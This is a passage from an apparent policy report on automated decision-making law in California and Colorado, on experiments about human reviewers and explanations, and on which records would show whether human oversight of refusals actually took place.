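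California reaches a similar result through its definition of automated decision-making technology. Rules issued by the state's privacy regulator cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

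This is a clear test, and the doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds would fail it. A business that uses covered technology has to tell people beforehand, explain the logic on request and in many cases let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. But a business that believes its reviewers pass the test will conclude that the rules do not cover its technology and that it does not have to tell people anything. The regulator or the state's attorney general could check whether it is right. A rejected applicant cannot sue over these rules. They also do not bind government agencies, so they would not help a Californian Ruth with a public benefits office.

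### Colorado's wider rule

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* has a different trigger. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 AI law that the state had not begun to enforce. In April, a federal court suspended enforcement of the older law at the joint request of the company xAI and the state's attorney general (National Law Review, 2026).

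The Colorado General Assembly's new *Senate Bill 26-189* gives people rights whenever a system "materially influences" an important decision, whether or not a human also took part. To meet that test, the system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

Suppose a mortgage lender's model gives an applicant a poor score, and an analyst then reads her file and refuses the loan. California's rules probably don't cover this decision because of the analyst's involvement. Colorado's rules apply despite it. Within 30 days, the lender must send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. She can also ask which kinds of data the system used and where they came from, correct factual mistakes, and request a human review.

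The Act also defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than the European laws. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for Ruth would include the payslip, and must not "default to the system output". She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. Herbert, the hiring manager who could not see why the software had rejected April, would not have had enough information for such a review.

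However, this definition applies only to the second review, which people can request after a refusal. The Act requires the deployer to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and nothing obliges the deployer to tell the applicant afterwards what the reviewer read or why they agreed with the refusal. The applicant also gets no account of the first review. A second review will often be worth more to her than an explanation, since it may get her the loan. But if the second reviewer also defers to the score, the applicant will find that just as hard to notice.

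Like Article 86, Colorado's law requires a description of the system's role, so it is open to the same dispute over whether the initial notice must mention the first reviewer. Colorado may settle the question sooner, because its attorney general must issue rules on these notices by 1 January 2027, and the rules may include standards for describing that role. A rule requiring deployers to state whether anyone had considered evidence besides the system's output, and could have decided differently, would give applicants much of what they need.

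The deployer must keep any records reasonably necessary to show that it complied for at least three years. The Act's examples are mostly about software, such as version numbers and change logs. But without some record of what a reviewer read, a deployer would find it hard to show that she had considered the primary evidence.

### Who the Colorado law leaves out, and who can enforce it

Several of the people in the earlier cases would gain little from the Colorado law. It largely exempts health insurers and care providers that fall under the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers, so a patient like those in the Cigna case could not rely on its rules about notices and review. It covers work only where there is or may be an employment relationship, which excludes most ride-hailing drivers if they are self-employed. It also excludes fraud prevention, at least where the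 controls are legally required. It lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a government office.

People covered by the Act cannot enforce it themselves, because it creates no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can take action over a missing notice or a refused review. People keep any claims they already had under other laws, such as those against discrimination, but an applicant whose only complaint is that nobody properly reviewed her case depends on the attorney general to act.

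Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation before going to court, if it can be corrected and the deployer did not act knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes this as notice and an opportunity to cure. This is reasonable for a small company that misunderstood a new law, but it can mean a long wait for the applicant. If a lender sends the applicant no notice within the 30 days, and the attorney general writes to it as soon as they are over, the lender can still delay the notice until about three months after the refusal, whereas Ruth had only a month to appeal.

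The state has budgeted little for this work. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the Act in the financial year ending in June 2027, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The Act will be in force for only half of that year, and the department may find money elsewhere. But one person working two days a week could investigate very few reviews, and would probably have to rely on complaints from people who had somehow found out that their reviews had failed.

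## What experiments show about explanations, oversight and appeals

Colorado gives some people a right to a second human review, on the assumption that a properly informed reviewer will notice a bad output. EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, on the assumption that they can then judge whether to contest the decision. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions. The evidence on reviewers is more direct because researchers have watched professionals make choices for money, whereas in studies of people affected by decisions, participants usually only imagine a refusal.

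### Reviewers who often disagreed and still discriminated

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight stops a biased system from producing discriminatory decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The Centre published a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025.

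The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the applicants. To imitate a job, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To imitate a loan, they received 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and chose how many to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

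Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair model's advice and 477 had the generic model's. They earned more if an applicant they chose performed well. Their screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These reviewers therefore knew much more about their system than the Dutch benefits reviewers did, and they were free to disagree with it.

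Participants often disagreed with the model. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. The Commission's two summaries of this result are compatible, since participants gave little weight to either model. EU Policy Lab (2024) says the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not its makers had programmed it for fairness.

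But even a little weight changed who got chosen. Participants who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model, this preference disappeared. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, participants discriminated against women. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove their nationality bias.

Suppose a model prefers the man in each of 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants, and reviewers choose him 55% of the time. They reject the model's advice 450 times, yet 550 men and only 450 women get the job. A 45% override rate would look like vigorous oversight compared with the Polish advisers' rate of under 1%, but it would not show that the reviewers had corrected the right cases. A rejected woman could learn very little from it about her own case.

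Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. This is some evidence against assuming that reviewers defer whenever they can. However, the participants made only 12 choices and had no backlog or supervisor, so the result is weak evidence about an office where people review sixty cases in an afternoon. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the model, so their disagreement with it was not especially well judged. Professional experience may also be of little use for the task, which was predicting how fast a stranger can add up numbers.

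In interviews and workshops after the experiment, 13 volunteers put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, a finding that accounts of the study sometimes include. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The group is too small and self-selected to establish how common this attitude is, but the attitude would undermine the condition that reviewers have fitting intentions. Like the Polish advisers, the volunteers wanted to know when they should override a recommendation. They also wanted to know whether their past decisions had turned out to be right.

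### Whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes

To test whether an explanation helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, researchers have to separate the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often participants gave up their own answer for the AI's, and counted a switch to a right answer as warranted trust and a switch to a wrong one as overtrust.

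Participants with no previous experience of AI switched to right answers 76.7% of the time when they had a written explanation. But written explanations seemed to convince this group most whether or not the AI was right. Experienced participants were more discriminating. Written explanations produced their best result, but they still switched 36.9% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 51.1% when it was right.

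*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) tested people who were right 63% of the time on their own, with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations did not help them judge when to trust the AI or make their final predictions more accurate. An earlier experiment by Lai and Tan found that explanations improved results, but its AI was far better than the humans, so they could do better simply by trusting it more. The accuracy of final decisions alone may therefore not show whether people can judge when to trust an AI.

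On the 2020 figures, a reviewer who accepted every AI output would make 75 right decisions in 100 instead of 63, but would catch none of the AI's 25 mistakes. An office might reasonably be pleased with the improvement, but telling the 25 people whose decisions were wrong that a member of staff had checked their cases would not help them.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) suggests how this happens. Its participants thought aloud while they worked. They discounted the AI when they had a strong view of the right answer. Otherwise, they studied the explanation more closely, and tended to defer to the AI if they found nothing wrong with the explanation or could not understand it. If Ruth's reviewer did not understand why "uneven monthly earnings" had raised her score, he might confirm the refusal because he had no specific objection. Such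 explanations would help reviewers least when they were unsure of the right answer and most needed help.

Some forms of explanation may work better than others. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation, scores for how much each factor mattered, and two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one alternative, such as the payroll figure that would have brought Ruth's score down to 52. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as every payroll figure that would have kept her score under 70. Compared with no explanation, only interval counterfactuals significantly improved both participants' understanding of the model and their demonstrated trust in it.

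The participants in that study learned the true answer after submitting their own. A benefits reviewer may never find out that he wrongly refused a claimant unless she appeals and the office tells him the result. He would have fewer chances to learn when the model makes mistakes, so the same explanations might help him less.

### How explanations affect the people refused

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked (a process explanation), another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third received none. UCD Smurfit School announced the results in 2026 in *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

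On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. A measure of emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the process explanation and to 4.33 with the outcome explanation. Both figures are still above the middle of the scale, so on average participants who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing.

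The study appears to be "Explanation matters", which the law professor Brian Barry presented at a workshop in 2025. Trinity College Dublin's page *Professor Brian Barry* lists it as a conference paper and lists no journal version. The press release gives averages but not how widely the answers varied. Its figures show what people said they would do, since nobody had a real case to appeal.

A general explanation of how an AI system works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for the outcome explanation, even though people cannot learn from it whether the court decided their own case correctly. This may have been reasonable, since someone who suspects that a system is arbitrary can sensibly become less suspicious when she learns how it works. But participants may also have been less inclined to appeal simply because they felt better treated. According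 to UCD Smurfit School, feeling respected accounted for between 61 and 72% of the link between explanations and trust. People could feel respected by a courteous letter even if the decision in it was wrong.

*Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, by Henning and Langenbach, similarly finds that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. The experiment appears to have had 4,250 participants, who considered decisions about where to send refugees within a country, who gets a daycare place and whom a university admits. People evidently value reasons outside court too, although a decision that seems fair may still be wrong.

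According to the press release, the Dublin explanations also covered only the AI. The workbook *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021) tells organisations that where a human is meaningfully involved, they must also explain how and why that person reached a judgement with the AI's help. People might react quite differently to an account of what the judge did with the recommendation, particularly if it showed that the judge had hardly looked at the case.

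### What a fall in appeals can mean

Fewer appeals would be good if explanations helped people recognise that the decision was correct, but bad if explanations reassured people who had a good case.

Suppose an office refuses 200 people, 100 of them wrongly, and without explanations 60 people from each group appeal. When the office starts to explain its decisions, the number of appeals falls from 120 to 80. If those 80 appeals come from 60 people with a good case and 20 without one, the explanations have spared 40 people a pointless appeal. If they come from 20 people with a good case and 60 without one, 40 people have given up money they were owed. The office would see the same fall in appeals and save the same amount of work in both cases.

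The Dublin study does not distinguish between these possibilities. Every participant received an unfavourable decision, and the university does not mention varying whether it was correct. To separate understanding from misplaced reassurance, researchers would need to give some participants a correct decision and others a wrong one, explain the decision to only some people in each group, and compare how much the explanation lowered appeals in the two groups. A useful explanation would lower appeals mainly among people with a correct decision, and might well raise them among those with a wrong one.

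Participants would also need a way to notice the mistake. In a version based on Ruth's case, everybody could receive a payslip and a refusal letter, but only some payslips would show that the extra income was late holiday pay, and only some letters would cite a rule that counts it in the month it arrives. If the researchers recorded half of the decisions as wrong but showed everyone the same documents, participants would have no basis for reacting differently to wrong and correct decisions, and the comparison would be worthless.

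The letters could also usefully vary in how they describe the human review. Some could state that the reviewer had read the payslip, others that he had confirmed sixty refusals at once, and others only that a member of staff had reviewed the case. If people who had been wrongly refused appealed more often after learning about the sixty refusals, that would be good evidence that an account of the review helps them. If all three letters had the same effect, the case for putting such an account in every letter would be weaker, although a regulator might still want the information.

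Even with this design, fewer appeals among people whom the office refused correctly under its rules would not always be an improvement. Some of them may appeal because they think the rule is unfair. An explanation can also discourage people who still think the decision is wrong, for instance by making the system sound too sophisticated to argue with, so the researchers would have to ask participants why they decided not to appeal.

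Research on real cases is even scarcer. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers and organisations evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting affected the people whose cases went through it. The evaluations it covers mostly concern efficiency and how well tools perform their tasks. A court or benefits office that already wants to change its letters could send the new version in a random half of its cases and ask independent assessors to check a sample of decisions from both halves.

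### Oversight tested separately

The Dublin researchers varied only the explanation. In an experiment published in 2023, Yurrita and colleagues had varied explanations, human oversight and the possibility of appeal separately. Yurrita Semperena's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), places the experiment in a series of studies. She recruited participants online and asked them how fair they found the handling of a loan application.

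Explanations improved informational fairness, which is roughly whether people feel they were given an adequate account of the decision. The possibility of appeal improved procedural fairness, which concerns the process itself. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

That result is some evidence against the suspicion that a sentence like "A member of staff reviewed your case" is an easy way to make a refusal more acceptable. Perhaps people don't put much trust in such a sentence. But failing to find an effect in one experiment does not show that there is none, and participants may have had too little detail about the oversight to form a view.

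Yurrita Semperena therefore investigated human involvement further, with interviews and then a larger quantitative study. This time, human intervention made decisions seem fairer. The profile of the decision-makers, the type of model and the source of the data affected how people saw the intervention. She used a framework for assessing whether people consider a decision-maker able, well-meaning and honest. She recommends thinking of human intervention more broadly than as one person who makes the final decision.

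The later result fits the idea that people respond to details about who was involved and how, which would favour a fuller account of the review. But it does not show that the details helped people judge the review more accurately. Ruth might think her refusal was fairer after reading that an experienced, well-trained employee had handled it, but she would be mistaken if he had pressed "confirm" once for sixty claims. Fairness ratings can show whether a description of oversight convinces people, but measuring the quality of the oversight requires examining the reviewers' decisions, as the Joint Research Centre did.

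### What people say they need in order to appeal

In interviews and discussions, people often connect explanations with appeals without being prompted. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of what people want from automated decisions. Another said an explanation might show you that there is no reason to appeal. Participants also wanted explanations so that they could correct wrong data, expose discrimination or do better next time. One would accept any result as long as someone took them through the process. That is understandable, but it means they would accept a wrong decision if someone explained it well.

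For her thesis, Yurrita Semperena interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. She concluded that contesting a decision is cooperative work, and that what people could do depended on their dealings with officials and third parties. Themes in the interviews included making sense of the decision together, social support and how responsibility is spread across several actors. If so, an explanation addressed to Ruth alone may not be enough. She might also need an official who will answer questions about it, or an adviser who knows that late holiday pay often causes trouble.

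A more basic problem is that people may not suspect that a computer was involved, or may not know that they can ask for a person. The Dutch data protection authority commissioned a survey, which 1,480 residents completed in April 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that 37% did not know they have a right to human intervention in important automated decisions, whereas 89% knew they can ask what an organisation does with their data. In the same survey, 37% claimed a right that does not exist, "not to be treated by a computer", though the two groups may overlap.

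The true share of people unaware of this right could be higher. The research firm invited 10,000 members of a volunteer panel, and only 15% completed the questionnaire. People who join such a panel and answer questions about algorithms probably know more about the subject than most. Even in the most digitally skilled group, 40% wrongly believed that they had no such right.

In the same survey, 19% of respondents said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the data protection authority and 39% did not complain at all. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know that they could, 27% did not know where or how, 20% thought the matter was not serious enough and 18% saw no point.

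These last percentages come from only about 110 people, so each could easily be off by eight or nine points. The question, as PPC Land reports it, also does not mention automation, so some of the decisions may have involved no computer. Still, the answers are another reason to be careful with appeal figures. The Dublin participants who rated their intention to appeal knew from the question that they could, but a real claimant may badly want to contest a refusal and never find out how.

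One of the survey's scenarios described a person who has waited a long time for social housing and is never invited to a viewing, although others in the same position are. Only 36% thought an algorithm was probably responsible. The scenario came from a real case. A man named Jason asked for a copy of his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him in the first round of selection. He had never received a refusal that he could appeal.

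## The facts that reveal a failure of oversight, and objections to disclosing them

Jason found the mistake in his housing case by asking for a copy of his data. If an employee had looked at the miscalculated income and let it pass, the copy might not have shown that the employee had seen it, because few organisations record what their reviewers do. People in his position therefore need organisations to keep such records.

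### Four groups of facts

The earlier cases suggest that it would help to have records of how the deployer designed the review, what happened in one person's case, the totals over many cases, and the appeal.

| Group | Fact | Failure it could reveal | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The reviewer's role and authority to change a result | Reviewers can only confirm, or need a manager's consent | Claimants, regulators, courts |
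| Design | Training, and written guidance on when to disagree | Reviewers cannot recognise a bad output or defend a change | Regulators, staff representatives |
| Design | What the reviewer's screen shows | Reviewers see a score without the evidence or the reasons for it | Advisers, regulators |
| Design | Time per case, workload and targets | Nobody could read the files in the time available | Regulators, journalists, researchers |
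| Individual case | Whether and when a person opened the file | No review took place | The claimant |
| Individual case | Which documents the reviewer read | The reviewer missed the decisive evidence | The claimant, the appeal body |
| Individual case | Why the reviewer agreed, and any change that somebody blocked | The reviewer deferred to the score, or a manager stopped a correction | The claimant, the appeal body |
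| Totals | Overrides, together with the number of wrong outputs | Reviewers miss most mistakes | Regulators, the public |
| Totals | Errors in a random sample of accepted outputs | Many wrong decisions stand because nobody appeals | Regulators, the public |
| Totals | Appeals and reversals, by type of case | The same mistake keeps recurring | Ombudsmen, campaign groups, the deployer |
| Redress | Who hears the appeal, and what they see first | The same team or the same score decides again | The claimant, advisers |
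| Redress | What the appeal body can change | Nobody can correct the result, or similar cases | The claimant, legislators |

Ruth could answer most of her questions with the facts about her own case. If she knew when the reviewer opened her March payslip, what he wrote about it and whether he tried to change the result, she would know which of the three histories matched her case.

Facts about the design can reveal a failure even if nobody kept a record of the individual case. A reviewer with sixty files to read in a four-hour afternoon has four minutes for each. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, the reviewer can have read at most 24 files properly, so at least 36 claimants did not get a proper reading. Ruth could not tell whether she was one of them, but she would have a good reason to ask.

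### What sixty overrides show

Deployers that publish anything about their reviewers are likely to start with the override rate, because software can count overrides, but that rate is hard to interpret without a second number.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 results in a year, and 500 are wrong. Reviewers look at all 10,000 and override 60. Even if every override corrected a mistake, the reviewers caught only 60 of the 500 errors (12%) and approved the other 440.

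The true share is probably lower, because reviewers sometimes change a result that was correct. If 45 of the 60 overrides were right, the reviewers caught 9% of the 500 mistakes but added 15 of their own, leaving 470 wrong decisions. If only 30 were right, the reviewers made as many mistakes as they corrected.

Suppose the office reports the 60 overrides but not the 500 wrong outputs. Readers could not tell whether the system made only 60 mistakes and attentive reviewers found them all, or made 500 and passive reviewers let nearly all of them through. The override rate is 0.6% in both cases. The Polish figure of just under 1 in 100 is ambiguous for the same reason.

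A random sample can be used to estimate the missing number, as it could for unappealed insurance denials. If an independent assessor checked 400 of the 9,940 accepted results and found 18 wrong, that would suggest about 450 mistakes in all, though the true number could easily be between 250 and 650. That is precise enough to show that the system isn't nearly perfect. But as the EDPS points out, checks on a sample come after the decisions have taken effect, and a mistake in a case outside the sample can go unnoticed.

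### Planted test cases

Deployers can also test reviewers with cases whose right answer the deployer already knows. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which security services use in X-ray screening. Software inserts realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught or missed them. This is meant to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare.

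A benefits office could add 50 invented claims to its reviewers' queue over a year, each with a plainly wrong proposal to refuse, such as one based on the payroll record of somebody else with the same name. If the reviewers caught 6 of the 50, their detection rate would be 12%. Assuming they notice real mistakes about as often, and their 60 overrides in real cases were all justified, the system must have made about 60 ÷ 0.12 = 500 mistakes. If they caught 45 of the 50, the same calculation would give only about 67 mistakes. The office could then tell whether the system makes few mistakes or the reviewers miss many, without examining any real file again.

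The estimate is rough. With 6 catches in 50 tests, the number of real mistakes could be from about 250 to 1,100. The invented mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones, and the office can only plant kinds of mistake it has thought of. For example, it is unlikely to have planted a rule that wrongly counts late holiday pay if it believed the rule was right.

The office should also plant some correct refusals, because a reviewer who changed every result would catch every planted mistake. It should not use real claimants for the test, since a real person would lose their rent support if the reviewers missed a mistake. According to the EDPS's summary, Laux wants institutions to publish the results of tests of their human oversight. A detection rate would be a good result to publish, because people can understand it without knowing how the model works.

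### Proposals that would supply these facts

Several existing proposals would provide some of the facts in the table. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) offers the most complete record-keeping scheme. It divides an automated decision process into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions, and investigating them afterwards. At each stage, the people responsible work out who may have to answer to whom, and keep the records needed to do so.

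Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens at the decision-making stage, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure. Uber had a protocol for its risk team, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal wanted to know what the team had done. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when people don't record how an organisation works because they don't realise that anyone will need to know. For example, a benefits office might keep every version of its model for years but never think to log whether reviewers open payslips.

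They set four tests for the information: it should be relevant to the person or body receiving it, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. Suppose the office's log shows that Ruth's payslip was on the reviewer's screen for eleven minutes. This is relevant, but it may not accurately reflect how long he spent reading, because he could have been away from his desk. A recording of every mouse movement might settle the matter, but would be disproportionate for a rent claim. Ruth could not understand a raw log file, so somebody would have to explain it to her in a sentence.

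Cobbe and colleagues take their approach from English administrative law, in which courts generally examine how a public body reached a decision, and seldom whether the decision was right. An official may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to somebody else. She must consider all relevant information and ignore anything irrelevant. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, so a claimant may need other evidence of what the official considered. A log showing that nobody opened the payslip would be strong evidence that the office had ignored relevant information.

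Australian law does more to provide reasons. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes the "statement of reasons" that people entitled to appeal a government decision can request. The statement should contain the findings on the important facts, the evidence for those findings and the reasons for the decision. In Ruth's case, the finding would be that her income was over the limit in March, the evidence would be the payslip, and the reason would be the rule on late payments. A reviewer who had not opened the payslip could not honestly cite it as evidence.

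According to Lyons and colleagues, it is also best practice in Australia to warn people of a likely refusal and let them respond before the decision is made. A short message asking Ruth why her March pay was so high might have settled the matter before anyone needed to explain a refusal. Asking first would help many claimants more than a better refusal letter, although it delays the decision and does not help if the reviewer ignores the answer.

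The type of appeal affects which facts are useful. In a merits review, the appeal body looks at the facts again and can make a new decision, so Ruth mainly needs her payslip and the rule. In a judicial review, the court considers only whether the process was lawful, so she needs to know what the reviewer did. If it was not, the court can order the office to decide again.

Yurrita's process-centric explanations would add the reasons behind a system's design. Developers already have standard documents that describe the data a model learned from. A process-centric explanation would also give affected people or their lawyers the developers' reasons for choosing those data and the harm the choice might do. If the idea covered oversight too, the office would have to explain why reviewers see the score before the file, and why it expects them to clear sixty cases in an afternoon. The reason for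 the workload might be that the office could not afford more staff. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. Yurrita lists obstacles, including developers who do not notice that they are making debatable choices, and organisations that give them no incentive to record those choices.

Britain already publishes some of this information in a public register. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), public bodies publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The standard is mandatory for government departments and for related bodies that deliver public services, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The government recommends it for other public bodies, such as local councils, but does not require it.

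Each record has a short summary for the public and a longer part for readers such as journalists and campaign groups. The longer part has fields for what the tool shows the decision-maker, how people review its results, what training they need and how to appeal. The guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), illustrates these fields with an invented council that uses software to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. Its staff "sense check" the allocations and can override them. The council also counts the overrides and successful appeals, but the sample record gives neither number, so a parent who read it would learn that staff can change the software's choice but not whether they ever have.

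The register is therefore useful for facts about design, and it could easily provide totals if its template included them, but it cannot provide information about one person's case. According to the Open Government Partnership, officials considered adding appeal mechanisms during work on a data protection bill in 2022 and 2023, but thought this inappropriate while the standard was still a pilot.

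### A sample notice

None of these proposals provides a text that an office could put in a refusal letter. If Ruth's reviewer had read everything and agreed with the refusal, the office could replace "A member of staff reviewed your case" with something like this:

> Our software compared your application with payroll records and proposed a refusal. A trained benefits officer, who had already seen the software's score, then reviewed your case and opened your application and March payslip on 14 April. The payslip shows holiday pay from earlier months. We count late payments as income in the month they arrive, so your income in March was above the limit. The officer could have approved your claim without asking a manager, but did not propose a different result. You can appeal until 15 May. An officer from another team will read your documents before seeing the score or the first officer's conclusion,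 and can approve your claim. If you still disagree, you can go to the independent tribunal. You can also ask us for the officer's note and a record of when we opened your documents.

Ruth could see from this that sending the payslip again would be pointless and that she should dispute the rule on late payments. She could also check the account against the log.

If a manager had blocked the reviewer, the fourth paragraph would have to say, "The officer proposed to approve your claim, and a manager refused." If nobody had opened the file, an honest notice would say that an officer had confirmed sixty refusals together without opening any documents. An office would not want to send that letter, so it would have a strong incentive to read the files first. The offer of the log matters because the office might also be tempted to lie.

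The instructions on appealing can affect whether people appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users about the removal of their posts. Of these, 245 chose not to appeal, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply.

### Gaming

Deployers often object, as Uber and the Home Office did, that people will use information about a system to cheat it. The objection is strongest for facts about what nobody checks. If the office announces that reviewers read only the latest payslip, a dishonest claimant will forge an earlier one.

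The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance suggests dealing with this by limiting detail about a tool's technical design and data, and adds that information on how the tool fits into the wider decision process may still be safe to publish. Most of the facts in the table seem safe to publish too. A cheat gains nothing from learning that an officer opened Ruth's payslip on 14 April, or that officers can overrule the software without a manager. The sample notice leaves out the cut-off score because a cheat could try to stay under it, but the office should explain the cut-off to a claimant unless it has a concrete reason to fear abuse.

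Managers could also manipulate the figures, and this is harder to prevent. If regulators become suspicious of override rates below 1%, a manager may tell reviewers to change a few results each week. The rate would look acceptable, but some claimants would get a worse decision. Publishing a detection rate or an independently measured error rate next to the override rate would give managers less reason to do this, because random changes improve neither.

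### Staff privacy and blame

Managers could use a record of what each reviewer opened, and when, to monitor how fast employees work, as Cigna did with its medical directors. This would put pressure on reviewers to rush, even though the log is meant to protect claimants. The office could limit this risk by deleting detailed logs once the time for appeals and legal claims has passed, and by banning their use for speed targets.

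Claimants seldom need the reviewer's name, but they do need to know the reviewer's role, training and authority, and whether someone else will hear the appeal. The ATRS guidance similarly recommends listing a team's email address, rather than an individual's, as the contact for a record. Totals can still identify someone if a team has only one or two reviewers. In that case, the office could combine figures from several years or give them only to a regulator.

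Disclosure also risks directing blame at the most junior person involved. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such people "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the driver, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. If Ruth learns only that the reviewer confirmed sixty refusals with one click, she will probably conclude that he was lazy.

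Ruth might think differently if she also knew that the reviewer had four minutes for each file and that his manager praised fast colleagues. This is a good reason to disclose facts about the design along with facts about the case. The EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system and its procedures allowed a mistake, rather than why a particular person did not stop it. A reviewer who had enough time and authority and opened nothing still deserves some of the blame, but his employer can deal with that without giving Ruth his name.

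Records can also protect junior staff. If the software logs each attempted override, the blocked reviewer can prove that he tried to approve Ruth's claim. Without the log, his manager could later say he never raised the problem.

### Cost

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, warns that the duty to explain fully automated decisions may stop organisations from making wide use of their new freedom to automate. The concern is partly justified, because explanations take staff time. If officers spent two minutes writing a note on each of 10,000 cases a year, the notes would take about 333 hours, or nine working weeks for one person.

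The office does not need to write full notes on claims it pays, since nobody will contest them. Software can fill in the times, the documents opened and the standard sentences about authority and appeals. An ATRS record takes about three to five hours to complete once a team has gathered the information, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance, and one record covers every case the tool handles.

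An office may also find the notes expensive because its reviewers would have to start reading the files, but that expense comes from the review it already says it carries out. If it cannot afford to review every file, it could openly automate the decision where the law allows this, or check a random sample and say that it checks only a sample.

The burden would mostly fall on large organisations. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* reports that 1% of UK businesses, but 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and that it is much more common in the public sector. The figures may be too low because businesses do not always recognise that their tools make decisions.

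Smaller companies still have a fair complaint about the work involved. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics. In one, the software company Adobe warned that having to review their own decisions could burden small businesses, which have fewer resources for it. A small employer could reasonably give rejected applicants two sentences about the review, but a benefits office that refuses thousands of people owes them a fuller explanation.

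### Too much information

More disclosure can also leave people knowing less, because it can bury the important facts. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish organisations that do this on purpose from those that do it because they have not considered what the reader needs. The patients' lawyers can search the mass of documents that Cigna has produced, but a single patient could not.

A deployer can avoid this by putting a few facts in the letter and providing the rest on request. The letter should contain whatever a person needs to decide whether to appeal, because she may have only a month and will not request documents she has never heard of. The sample notice has fewer than 150 words, but many claimants would still want an adviser to read it with them. Nobody appears to have tested whether people understand such a notice, so an office should test it with claimants before adopting it.

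### Reasons written afterwards

A reviewer can confirm a refusal without thinking about it and then write an excellent explanation of why it was right. People did this long before AI, and a claimant who reads only the explanation cannot easily tell when it has happened. A careful reviewer may also decide first and write up the reasons later, so writing them afterwards is not dishonest in itself. But reasons that an office writes after a complaint arrives are much weaker evidence of what happened than a note from the day of the decision.

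Language models make the problem worse. Until recently, if a reviewer's note mentioned something that appeared only in the file, such as the holiday pay line on Ruth's payslip, an office could expect that he had looked at the file. A language model with access to the files could now write sixty such notes in a few minutes, with the right details and in the reviewer's usual style. Some of the notes might describe checks that nobody had made. The short entry that seemed a good remedy for the unequal duty to explain at the Home Office would prove much less if software could fill it in.

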